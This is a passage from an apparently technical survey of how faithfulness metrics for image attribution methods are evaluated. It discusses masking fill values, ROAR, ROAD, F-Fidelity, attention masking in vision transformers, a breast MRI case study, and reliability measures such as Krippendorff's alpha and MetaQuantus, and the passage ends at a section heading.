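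The results in *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) are harder to interpret. The paper uses the metric as an additional test of its attribution method on four networks and two image datasets, but does not give the subset size, number of subsets or fill value. Many of the scores are close to zero, with standard deviations of about 0.10 to 0.13. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, for example, the four scores range from −0.017 to −0.005.

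With 100 subsets, the score for a single image with a true correlation of zero would have a standard deviation of 0.10. The paper describes its published figures as standard deviations over five runs and says that its results are averages over 1,000 images. Averaging over that many images would reduce subset noise of this size to about 0.003. The published figures therefore look more like the spread of individual scores than the uncertainty of the averages, and they can't be used to tell which of the small differences are real.

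Mehrotra and colleagues' method does not always score highest on this metric, although they write that it consistently outperforms the others. It has a clear lead in some cases, such as ImageNet with a ResNet, where it scores 0.251 and no other method exceeds 0.004. But with a DenseNet, it scores 0.034 on ImageNet, where a rival method scores 0.059, and 0.029 on a dataset of bird photographs, where another scores 0.144. On three of the remaining five combinations of model and dataset, it leads the next method by 0.001 or less.

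Metrics with the same name can also have different settings. Caicedo and colleagues report a "faithfulness correlation" that masks one feature at a time and computes Spearman's correlation between the resulting changes and the average absolute attributions. Their version uses no random subsets, so it has no k or N to report and no noise from sampling subsets, and its scores are not comparable with those in the other papers.

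## What replaces a masked feature, and why it matters

When masking lowers a model's score, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may be failing on an input unlike anything in its training data. The second possibility is the main objection to every metric described so far.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the dataset mean, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies of the network trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to name the object, and accuracy fell mostly because the original network could not use it in that form.

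That inability is also a fact about the original network, which an attribution is meant to explain. But it is little evidence of which features mattered, since masking random pixels was enough to cause it.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. It labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Across many images, its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first.

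### What each fill value leaves in or adds

The colour that zero represents depends on how the pixel values are scaled. With raw pixel values, zero is black. Gevaert and colleagues rescale each dataset so that zero is its average pixel value. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), pixel values run from −1 to 1 and zero is grey. A paper that reports only a "zero baseline" therefore leaves out part of the method.

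Zero is a popular replacement value because it removes a feature's term from a weighted sum. Jain and colleagues point out that this justification fails when the model also adds constants, or when only part of the image is masked.

**The dataset mean** is less extreme than black, but it fails to mask a feature that already has that value. Suppose a model adds 2 points to an applicant's score for every $10,000 of income, and the applicant earns the mean income of $40,000. Replacing the income with zero lowers the score by 8 points, while replacing it with the mean has no effect. Both results are correct, but the first compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and the second with an average earner.

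Any constant fill has this problem. In the four-feature model, suppose feature 1 equals the fill value, so masking it does nothing. The drops for the six pairs change from 5, 5, 6, 3, 1 and 1 to 0, 0, 1, 3, 1 and 1. Attribution A's MuFidelity at k = 2 then falls from 0.934 to −0.631. The best attribution is now (0, 1.5, 1.5, 1), which gives feature 1 no credit and scores 0.707. Integrated Gradients similarly gives too little credit to pixels close to its reference value. A metric that uses the same value as its fill can't detect this error.

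**Random noise** almost always changes the pixel, and it breaks up large areas better than a constant does. It also adds fine-grained texture that ordinary photographs lack, and makes the result depend on which values are drawn. The range of the noise matters too. Gevaert and colleagues draw values between 0 and 1 for images with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their noise brightens the masked pixels by half a standard deviation on average.

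In tabular data, an experimenter can replace a masked value with one from another row. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. For example, a 20-year-old applicant could end up with 30 years of credit history.

**Blur** replaces a pixel with an average of its neighbours. It avoids sharp edges but leaves a coarse version of the feature in place, so Petsiuk and colleagues did not use it for deletion.

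**In-painting** uses a generative model to fill the masked area with plausible content. Sarpong and Commey consider restricting masks to realistic inputs the principled solution, though this requires a second model that someone has to validate. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, are more sceptical. They note that an image can look plausible to people without belonging to the training distribution, and that in-painting replaces the feature with invented content instead of removing it.

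A very good generator can also undo the masking. If it learned from the horse photographs in the first section, it might paint the watermark back in. In-painting restores whatever the rest of the input predicts, so the resulting drop measures only the information that a feature adds to its surroundings.

### How much the scores depend on the fill

Gevaert and colleagues computed deletion and insertion on ImageNet with a constant fill (the dataset mean), blur and random noise, and correlated the results. They did the same for a version of deletion that removes whole image segments.

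| Fills compared | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and blur | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Constant and random | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Blur and random | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The insertion scores agree much less when one of the fills is random. A likely reason is that insertion starts with an input made entirely of fill. If Gevaert and colleagues apply their 15% limit on changed pixels to insertion too, the insertion images are always at least 85% fill.

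They conclude that different fills mostly give redundant information, and recommend choosing the most sensible one in advance. This is reasonable for deletion but harder to defend for insertion. The figures are also rank correlations averaged over attribution methods, so they appear to measure whether two fills give high scores to the same images. They don't measure whether the fills rank the methods in the same order, which matters because Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that the fill can change that order.

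Recent papers still rely heavily on the mean. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses it for deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation, with subsets of about 5% of the features. *MambaLIFT* (2026) replaces pixels with the mean colour, then repeats the comparison with a blur, keeping the attributions fixed. This check is useful but fairly easy to pass, since constant and blurred fills agree closely in the table above, and random noise would have been a harder test.

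### ROAR: retraining on masked data

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to let the model get used to the masks. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the dataset mean. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each masked training set, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
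4. Prefer the attribution method whose masks reduce accuracy the most.

Retraining makes the fill value familiar to the network, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

With retraining, three gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking, although they had appeared to work without it. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

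The main objection to ROAR is that it tests the data instead of the model, since a retrained network can use parts of the input that the original ignored. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason. For the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark in the images, a correct attribution would lead ROAR to remove the watermark, but a new network could learn to recognise the horse itself. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct attribution would get a poor score.

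Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the features were either uninformative or redundant. If they were redundant, accuracy should fall suddenly once the last copy of the information is removed. This argument is strongest for models that use most of the available information, which the watermark classifier did not do.

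Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence for ROAR. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model like theirs can use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. The original model therefore did rely on features that carried no information about the label by themselves. ROAR correctly showed that these features were uninformative, but the quick fall in accuracy without retraining partly reflected the model's actual reliance on them.

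Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a different problem, which is that ROAR results can improve when an attribution map gains no information about the model or the image. They smoothed maps with two standard filters that have no access to either. One filter improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76.

Smoothing can average out errors and leave a better ranking, even though it adds no information, so this doesn't prove that ROAR is wrong. In a second experiment, which is stronger evidence against ROAR, Song and colleagues removed either random pixels or one random rectangle from bird photographs, then retrained. With half of the image removed, accuracy was 71% for the pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. Both masks were chosen without using the model, yet ROAR scored the rectangle much better.

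This preference could explain part of Hooker and colleagues' main result. They observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each method's ROAR score together with how fragmented its masks are.

### ROAD: hiding the shape of the mask

Retraining also lets a network learn from the mask itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained model additional cues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Masking the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest hides the object, but the retrained network can infer the answer from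 the mask's position. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the attribution scores poorly even though it identified the right pixels.

To measure this leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

They describe the leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a class C, a mask M and a masked image x′ with the gaps filled in,

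I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is the information the filled image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to what the filled image already provides. With a constant fill, the mask is visible, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask's shape counts towards the result.

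Rong and colleagues use noisy linear imputation to make the filled pixels hard to spot. The method sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are missing too, it solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the exact pattern.

The new fill made the rankings from two removal orders agree much better. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least relevant first. With a constant fill and retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill, it was 0.61.

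The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. With a constant fill, the correlations between rankings with and without retraining were only 0.15 and 0.09 for the two removal orders. With the new fill, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

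Agreement between removal orders doesn't prove that a metric is right. Attribution C in the four-feature model has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, even without any fill or leakage, because the two tests measure different things. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable, and some inconsistencies remained in their results.

ROAD doesn't remove the preference for smooth masks either. In Song and colleagues' experiment, smoothing improved the ROAD result in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 78 of 81 with the other. They measured accuracy after retraining, so this is weaker evidence about ROAD in its usual form. ROAD's fill also shares a weakness with blur, since both carry colours and gradual changes from the edge of a gap into the middle.

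Researchers still use ROAD alongside simpler fills. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, reports deletion with a mean fill as well as ROAD.

### Giving less weight to strange inputs

Qiu and colleagues leave the masked images as they are and try to correct the score. They train a separate network to estimate how typical an image is, from 1 for the original to 0 for a fully grey image. They then multiply the model's probability by this estimate at each step of the deletion curve.

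The correction is seriously flawed because it rewards rankings that quickly make the image look strange, which is the opposite of its purpose. Strange-looking images get a small multiplier, which lowers the deletion score, and a lower score is better. The results are also partly circular, because Qiu and colleagues used the same network to build an improved version of RISE. On one dataset, this version had a worse ordinary deletion score than standard RISE (0.212 compared with 0.187) but a better corrected score (0.083 compared with 0.120).

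### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) also trains the network on masked inputs, but chooses the masks at random. Because the attributions don't influence training, the network cannot learn to infer the class from the shape of an attribution's mask. The same fine-tuned copy of the model is also used for every method being compared.

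1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a share β of their features removed at random.
2. Take the s highest-ranked features of an attribution, and remove a random fraction α of them.
3. Record how much the accuracy falls. A large fall is good.
4. Repeat the test with the features outside the top s, where a small fall is good.

The number of removed features must never exceed the number in the fine-tuning. For an input with d features and a planned fraction α₀, step 2 therefore uses

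α = min(α₀, βd/s).

For example, suppose an input has 1,000 features, β is 0.1 and α₀ is 0.5. An attribution's top 400 features would normally lose 200, but the limit is 100, so α falls to 0.25. Step 4 has a corresponding limit.

To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues needed attributions whose correct order they already knew. They made six versions of an attribution from an established method, adding random noise from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, so that each version should be worse than the last. They ranked these versions with F-Fidelity, ROAR, plain Fidelity and R-Fidelity. Plain Fidelity removes all of the top s features and R-Fidelity removes a random part of them, both using the original model without fine-tuning. They repeated the ranking for values of s from 5% to 95% of the input.

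The table shows the metrics' rank correlation with the known order when important features are removed from images. In this comparison, −1 is a perfect result, and a positive number means the metric tended to rank the noisier versions as better.

| Original attribution and dataset | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
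| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR did worst on Grad-CAM for CIFAR-100, where it ranked the versions almost exactly backwards. Only F-Fidelity's ranking correlated positively with the correct order, and the match was far from perfect.

When the metrics kept the important features and removed others, all four ranked the versions correctly on both image datasets. They differed more on sensor readings from boilers, with correlations of 0.22 for Fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, even plain Fidelity ranked the versions perfectly.

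R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in three of the table's four rows. Much of the improvement on images therefore seems to come from removing fewer features. Fine-tuning seems to make a clear difference only in the hardest case.

The check is well designed but narrow. It tests whether a metric detects added noise, but not whether the metric can rank attributions that differ systematically, as A, B and C do. It also relies on the original attribution being good, because noise may not make a poor one any worse.

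A milder form of the objection to ROAR applies here, because the attribution describes the original model rather than the fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's parameters, so it should change the model less than training from scratch would, but it could still shift which features the model relies on.

### Masking attention in vision transformers

With some models, there is no need for a fill value. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs one because it slides small filters across the whole grid of pixels. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content and position. In each layer, every token collects information from the others through a weighted average. The weight that token i gives to token j is

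wᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(aᵢₗ),

where aᵢⱼ is a relevance value computed by the network and the sum runs over all tokens.

To mask patch j, the experimenter sets aᵢⱼ to minus infinity for every i. This makes each weight wᵢⱼ zero, and the weights of the remaining tokens still add up to 1. The patch then has no influence on the rest of the calculation, and no black or grey square replaces it. Dropping the token before the first layer serves the same purpose.

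Jain and colleagues compared dropping tokens with blacking out pixels. When they dropped tokens from an image of a flatworm, a small vision transformer either still recognised it or called it a sea slug, a related class. ResNet-50's predictions were mostly unrelated to the image by the time a quarter of it was black. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) similarly shows that ResNet-50 misclassifies masked images that transformers classify correctly when they discard the masked tokens.

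The difference also affects faithfulness tests. Jain and colleagues took explanations from LIME, removed the highest-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. They tested each network with its own explanations, those of a copy trained from a different random start, those of the other type of network, and random ones. On ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate with all four, so the test did not distinguish real explanations from random ones. On the transformer, predictions changed most often with its own explanations, followed by those of its copy.

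Retraining both networks with half of the patches removed at random helped ResNet-50 considerably but made little difference to the transformer, which suggests that retraining is unnecessary when tokens can be dropped.

Attention masking still gives a transformer somewhat unusual input, because transformers usually train on complete sets of patches. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal where the gaps are, which could leak information if someone retrained the model. And the method can only remove whole patches, so it cannot test differences between neighbouring pixels.

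### A case study with breast MRI scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show how much the fill can change the conclusions. They used 1,022 single-breast scans from a public dataset, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a model on 792 scans and tested it on 116. The model uses a vision transformer to process each slice of a scan and a second transformer to combine the slices. It was far from reliable, with an accuracy of 0.57, although it was better at detecting malignant cases.

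They masked patches in steps of 5% and computed deletion scores with four kinds of masking:

- black, with a value ten standard deviations below the average
- white, with a value ten standard deviations above it
- the lowest intensity found in the same scan
- attention masking

The black and white values were both outside the range of the real scans. The table shows the deletion scores for a random ranking and four of the attribution methods. Gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and HiResCAM all use gradients, as Grad-CAM does. The first two combine them with the transformer's attention weights.

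| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masking, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, close to the random ranking's 0.355. Someone who used only black masking would conclude that none of the attributions was better than chance. With attention masking, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512.

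The random ranking should score fairly high, because masking random patches leaves much of the important content visible for a while. With black masking, it scored close to one third, which is roughly what a three-class model would average on uninformative input. The black patches seem to have ruined the prediction almost immediately, whichever parts of the image they covered.

Poolpol and colleagues write that with fixed-intensity fills, the methods perform similarly to random masking. Their figures support this for black but not for white, where the best method beat the random ranking by 0.077. The lowest intensity in the scan worked almost as well as attention masking, with a lead of 0.153 compared with 0.176. A fill within the normal range may therefore be adequate for this model, and black masking may fail because its value is extreme.

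The paper also emphasises that the order of the two best methods depends on how features are masked. But their scores differ by at most 0.010, well within the margins of error, so the study doesn't establish which is better under any of the four types of masking. The figures for another method, GMAR, are even less certain, because the paper reports its attention-masking score as 0.412 in one place and about 0.446 in another.

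Some attribution methods show what supports a particular class, while others, such as those that display raw attention weights, produce one map for all classes. Deletion measures confidence in one class, so it favours class-specific methods. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, and gradient attention rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. The two attention-only methods scored 0.407 and 0.413. Much of the gradient methods' apparent advantage therefore came from producing a separate map for each class.

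The study covers one task and one fairly inaccurate model, and the results may differ for models that make more confident predictions.

### Why larger subsets make the problem worse

Larger subsets help reduce noise, as the previous section showed, but masking more features usually takes the input further from the training data.

MuFidelity's subsets all have the same size, so if masking any k features lowers the score by an extra fixed amount, every drop increases equally and the correlation stays the same. In the four-feature model at k = 2, an extra drop of 2 for every pair would leave A's score at 0.934. The same effect would distort a deletion curve, because the extra drop would change as more features were masked.

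The protection fails when masking some subsets produces stranger images than masking others of the same size. For example, masking scattered cells may create a crossword-like pattern, while masking adjacent cells creates a single dark block. If this adds unrelated variation to the drops, with as much variance as the real differences, A's score falls to 0.66.

This changes the best subset size in the previous section's example, which had 100 features and constant noise. Suppose the strangeness of the masked inputs adds further noise, with a standard deviation 0.2k times that of the attributions.

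| k | Correlation with constant noise only | Correlation with added strangeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The best of these sizes is now 20 instead of 50. The 0.2k figure is invented, and the real relationship depends on the model, the units and the fill, but the highest correlation will generally shift towards smaller subsets.

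Very large masks can also push the score of nearly every masked input close to zero. All the drops are then close to the original score, which leaves little variation for the attributions to predict. The fall to 0.5% accuracy in Hooker and colleagues' experiment would have this effect on MuFidelity with k at 90% of the pixels.

Xplique by default masks about 20% of the image, which is close to the level at which ResNet-50's predictions became unrelated to the image in Jain and colleagues' experiment. They used black patches, so the model may tolerate more masking with another fill. An experimenter can test this by masking random subsets of increasing size and recording the average score and how often the prediction changes to an unrelated class. The test needs no attributions, so it can be run before any attribution method is evaluated. If the model fails at the chosen k, the options are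 a smaller k, a less disruptive fill, attention masking, or a copy of the model fine-tuned on random masks at least as large as those in the test.

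## Whether the metrics are consistent and agree with one another

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they check whether a test of either is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is meant to measure. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) explain in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. For example, a metric that ranked attribution methods alphabetically would give the same ranking for every input without measuring faithfulness.

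Checking a metric's validity directly would require correct attributions to compare against, which nobody has for a real network. So researchers have mostly studied whether a metric ranks attribution methods in the same order from one input to the next, and whether different metrics agree.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, such as several psychologists who assess the same patients. For a faithfulness metric, the images act as the raters. Each image ranks the attribution methods by their scores on that image, and

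α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance.

Suppose a metric ranks three methods on three images:

| | Method X | Method Y | Method Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

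For rankings without ties, the disagreement between two ranks is the square of their difference. Comparing the images in pairs gives a total disagreement of 2 for X, 6 for Y and 2 for Z. The total over all nine comparisons is 10, so the average, Dₒ, is 1.11. The average over all 36 pairs of numbers in the table, Dₑ, is 1.5, so alpha is 1 − 1.11/1.5 = 0.26.

This value is low, yet the average ranks of 1.33, 2 and 2.67 put the methods in a clear order. Alpha measures how well the ranking on one image predicts the ranking on another, not how certain the average ranking is. With many images, it nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of images. By the Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics, average rankings from two separate sets of N images should correlate at about Nα/(1 + (N − 1)α), which is 0.96 for an alpha of 0.18 and 100 images in each set.

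A low alpha doesn't prove that a metric is invalid either, because even a perfect metric would have a low alpha if the most faithful method really differed from image to image. The rule that validity requires reliability applies more strictly to repeated measurements of the same image.

### Rankings that change from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, brought these ideas to faithfulness metrics. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods:

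- sensitivity, which is the size of the gradient
- gradient times input
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer
- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values

They also included an edge detector, which traces outlines in the picture without using the network.

For deletion, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time and recorded the mean drop in the predicted class's probability. They did this with the most relevant pixels first and again with the least relevant first. They also calculated the correlation between attributions and drops for single pixels, which is MuFidelity with k = 1, using 100 randomly chosen pixels. The fill was either the dataset mean or random colours. These are some of the alphas:

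| Metric | Mean fill, with edge detector | Mean fill, without | Random fill, with edge detector | Random fill, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

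Psychologists often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and no metric here exceeded 0.48. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a method's average score does little to predict how faithful the method will be on a new image. This matters to anyone who relies on a single heatmap, such as a doctor looking at one scan.

Removing more pixels made the rankings more consistent, probably because larger removals have clearer effects. Including the edge detector also raised alpha in most cases, because it nearly always ranked near one end of the ranking. Alpha therefore depends on which methods a researcher compares, and adding an obviously poor method can raise alpha without improving the metric.

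The low alphas for the single-pixel correlation may be partly due to sampling noise. The average correlations were close to zero, and with 100 pixels the sampling error for each image is about 0.1. The pixels and colours were chosen at random, although Tomsett and colleagues considered repeatability irrelevant because the network and the attribution methods are deterministic. The signal-to-noise experiment described earlier showed that sampling noise can be large. Testing all 1,024 pixels would have removed this part of the inconsistency.

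### A reversal that more images would not fix

The average scores depended heavily on the order of removal. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the mean fill and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. The confidence intervals for these averages were very narrow, so a shortage of images did not cause the reversal.

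One explanation Tomsett and colleagues give is that edge-like heatmaps assign low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas removes little that the network needs. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible. Edge-like maps therefore score better when the least relevant pixels are replaced first, and worse when the most relevant are replaced first.

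The other explanation involves negative attributions, which gradient times input and DeepSHAP both produce. For these methods, the least-relevant-first order starts by removing evidence against the predicted class. Both did worse than random in this order. However, the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left the probability almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, both methods did better than random. Recording logits instead of probabilities would have been a useful check, since logits have no upper limit.

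### Why the fill can change rankings that seem to agree

For each attribution method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from two metrics across the 10,000 images. Rank correlations between the single-pixel correlation metric and most-relevant-first deletion ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity. Rank correlations between the two orders of deletion ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP.

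The correlation of 0.77 between the two deletion orders shows strong disagreement, because a large drop is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are. DeepSHAP therefore tended to look bad in one order on the images where it looked good in the other, probably because the network loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are missing. Since a small drop is good in least-relevant-first deletion, its slightly negative correlations with the single-pixel correlation indicate weak agreement, although the paper treats them as a sign of disagreement.

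Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets. Most pairs of different metrics correlated only weakly. The much stronger correlations between versions of one metric with different fills, described earlier, seem to conflict with the finding that the fill changed which method came first. An invented example shows how both can be true. These are deletion scores, so lower is better:

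| Method and fill | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, mean | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Y, mean | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| X, random | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Y, random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

For each method, the scores with the mean fill correlate perfectly over the images with the scores with the random fill. Yet X beats Y on every image with the mean fill and loses to it on every image with the random fill. Tomsett and colleagues also found that scores with their two fills correlated, at 0.57 to 0.77, although a different method ranked first with each fill. Picard and colleagues argue that the rankings from deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to the fill.

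Gevaert and colleagues also found strong negative correlations between the two removal orders and suggest computing only one of them to save time. This is risky because the two orders could still rank methods differently even when their scores correlate strongly over images, and a researcher who computed only one would miss the reversal.

Pooling results across datasets and models also affects these correlations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric based on how well a predictor built from the attributions reproduces the original model. Over all datasets, models and data splits together, its rank correlation was 0.628 with MuFidelity and 0.120 with infidelity. Within a single combination of dataset, model and split, it was 0.452 with MuFidelity and 0.433 with infidelity. The correlations within a combination are more useful to someone choosing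 a method, because that choice is normally for one model and one kind of data.

Gevaert and colleagues also found mostly low alphas for consistency between images. The values were generally highest for MNIST and FashionMNIST, the two datasets of small greyscale images, and no metric was the most consistent on every dataset. On the large images, masking whole segments gave more consistent rankings than masking pixels, as expected from its lower noise.

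Impact Coverage had the highest alphas. Unlike the other metrics, it adds a patch designed to fool the network and checks whether the attribution highlights the patch. Since the patch changed the prediction, the experimenter has a good idea of where the attribution should be. However, the test covers only images with such a patch, so good results may not carry over to ordinary images.

The ranking of methods also varied between datasets. DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, which takes much less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but worse on most MNIST images by almost every metric. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored better than DeepSHAP on most metrics but clearly worse when the experimenters removed whole segments or counted how many pixels they had to remove to change the predicted class.

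### Testing the metrics themselves

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, propose a general test for metrics, called MetaQuantus. They argue that nobody can verify a metric's score if nobody can verify the attribution that it scores. But an experimenter can change the input or the model by a known amount and observe how the metric responds. MetaQuantus makes two kinds of change:

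- **Minor changes** are small amounts of noise that leave the predicted class the same. The metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay about the same.
- **Disruptive changes** are large amounts of noise that change the predicted class. The metric's scores should change clearly and get worse.

This gives four measures between 0 and 1, and their average is the final result. On ImageNet, MuFidelity scored 0.480 and Pixel-Flipping, a form of deletion, scored 0.698. The table averages the results for changes to the input and to the model. The last column gives the expected results for a metric that returns random numbers, calculated from the definitions rather than taken from the paper.

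| Measure | MuFidelity | Pixel-Flipping | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor changes: similar scores | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Minor changes: same ranking | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Disruptive changes: different scores | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disruptive changes: worse scores | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.480 | 0.698 | 0.458 |

MuFidelity's result is almost the same as that of random numbers, which is clearest in the ranking measure. With three attribution methods, random rankings put a method in the same place one time in three, and MuFidelity did so 34% of the time. This does not prove that MuFidelity is useless, because the result applies to particular settings of the Quantus implementation, and sampling noise at that library's default settings could easily change the order of three methods.

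The disruptive test also has a conceptual flaw, because an attribution can describe a scrambled model accurately. For a linear model with a fill value of zero, gradient times input has a MuFidelity of 1, and randomising the weights does not change this. Both scores would be correct, but MetaQuantus would rate MuFidelity lower because the score did not get worse.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) uses MetaQuantus to test whether existing metrics improve when each attribution's score is compared with that of an inverted copy. The comparison made the tested metrics more reliable according to MetaQuantus, and Pixel-Flipping improved the most. For deletion, inverting the ranking means removing the least relevant features first, so the comparison resembles the area between the two removal curves described earlier. The comparison would not improve MuFidelity if inverting meant reversing the sign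 of every attribution, because that reversal only changes the sign of the correlation.

#### Training the model differently

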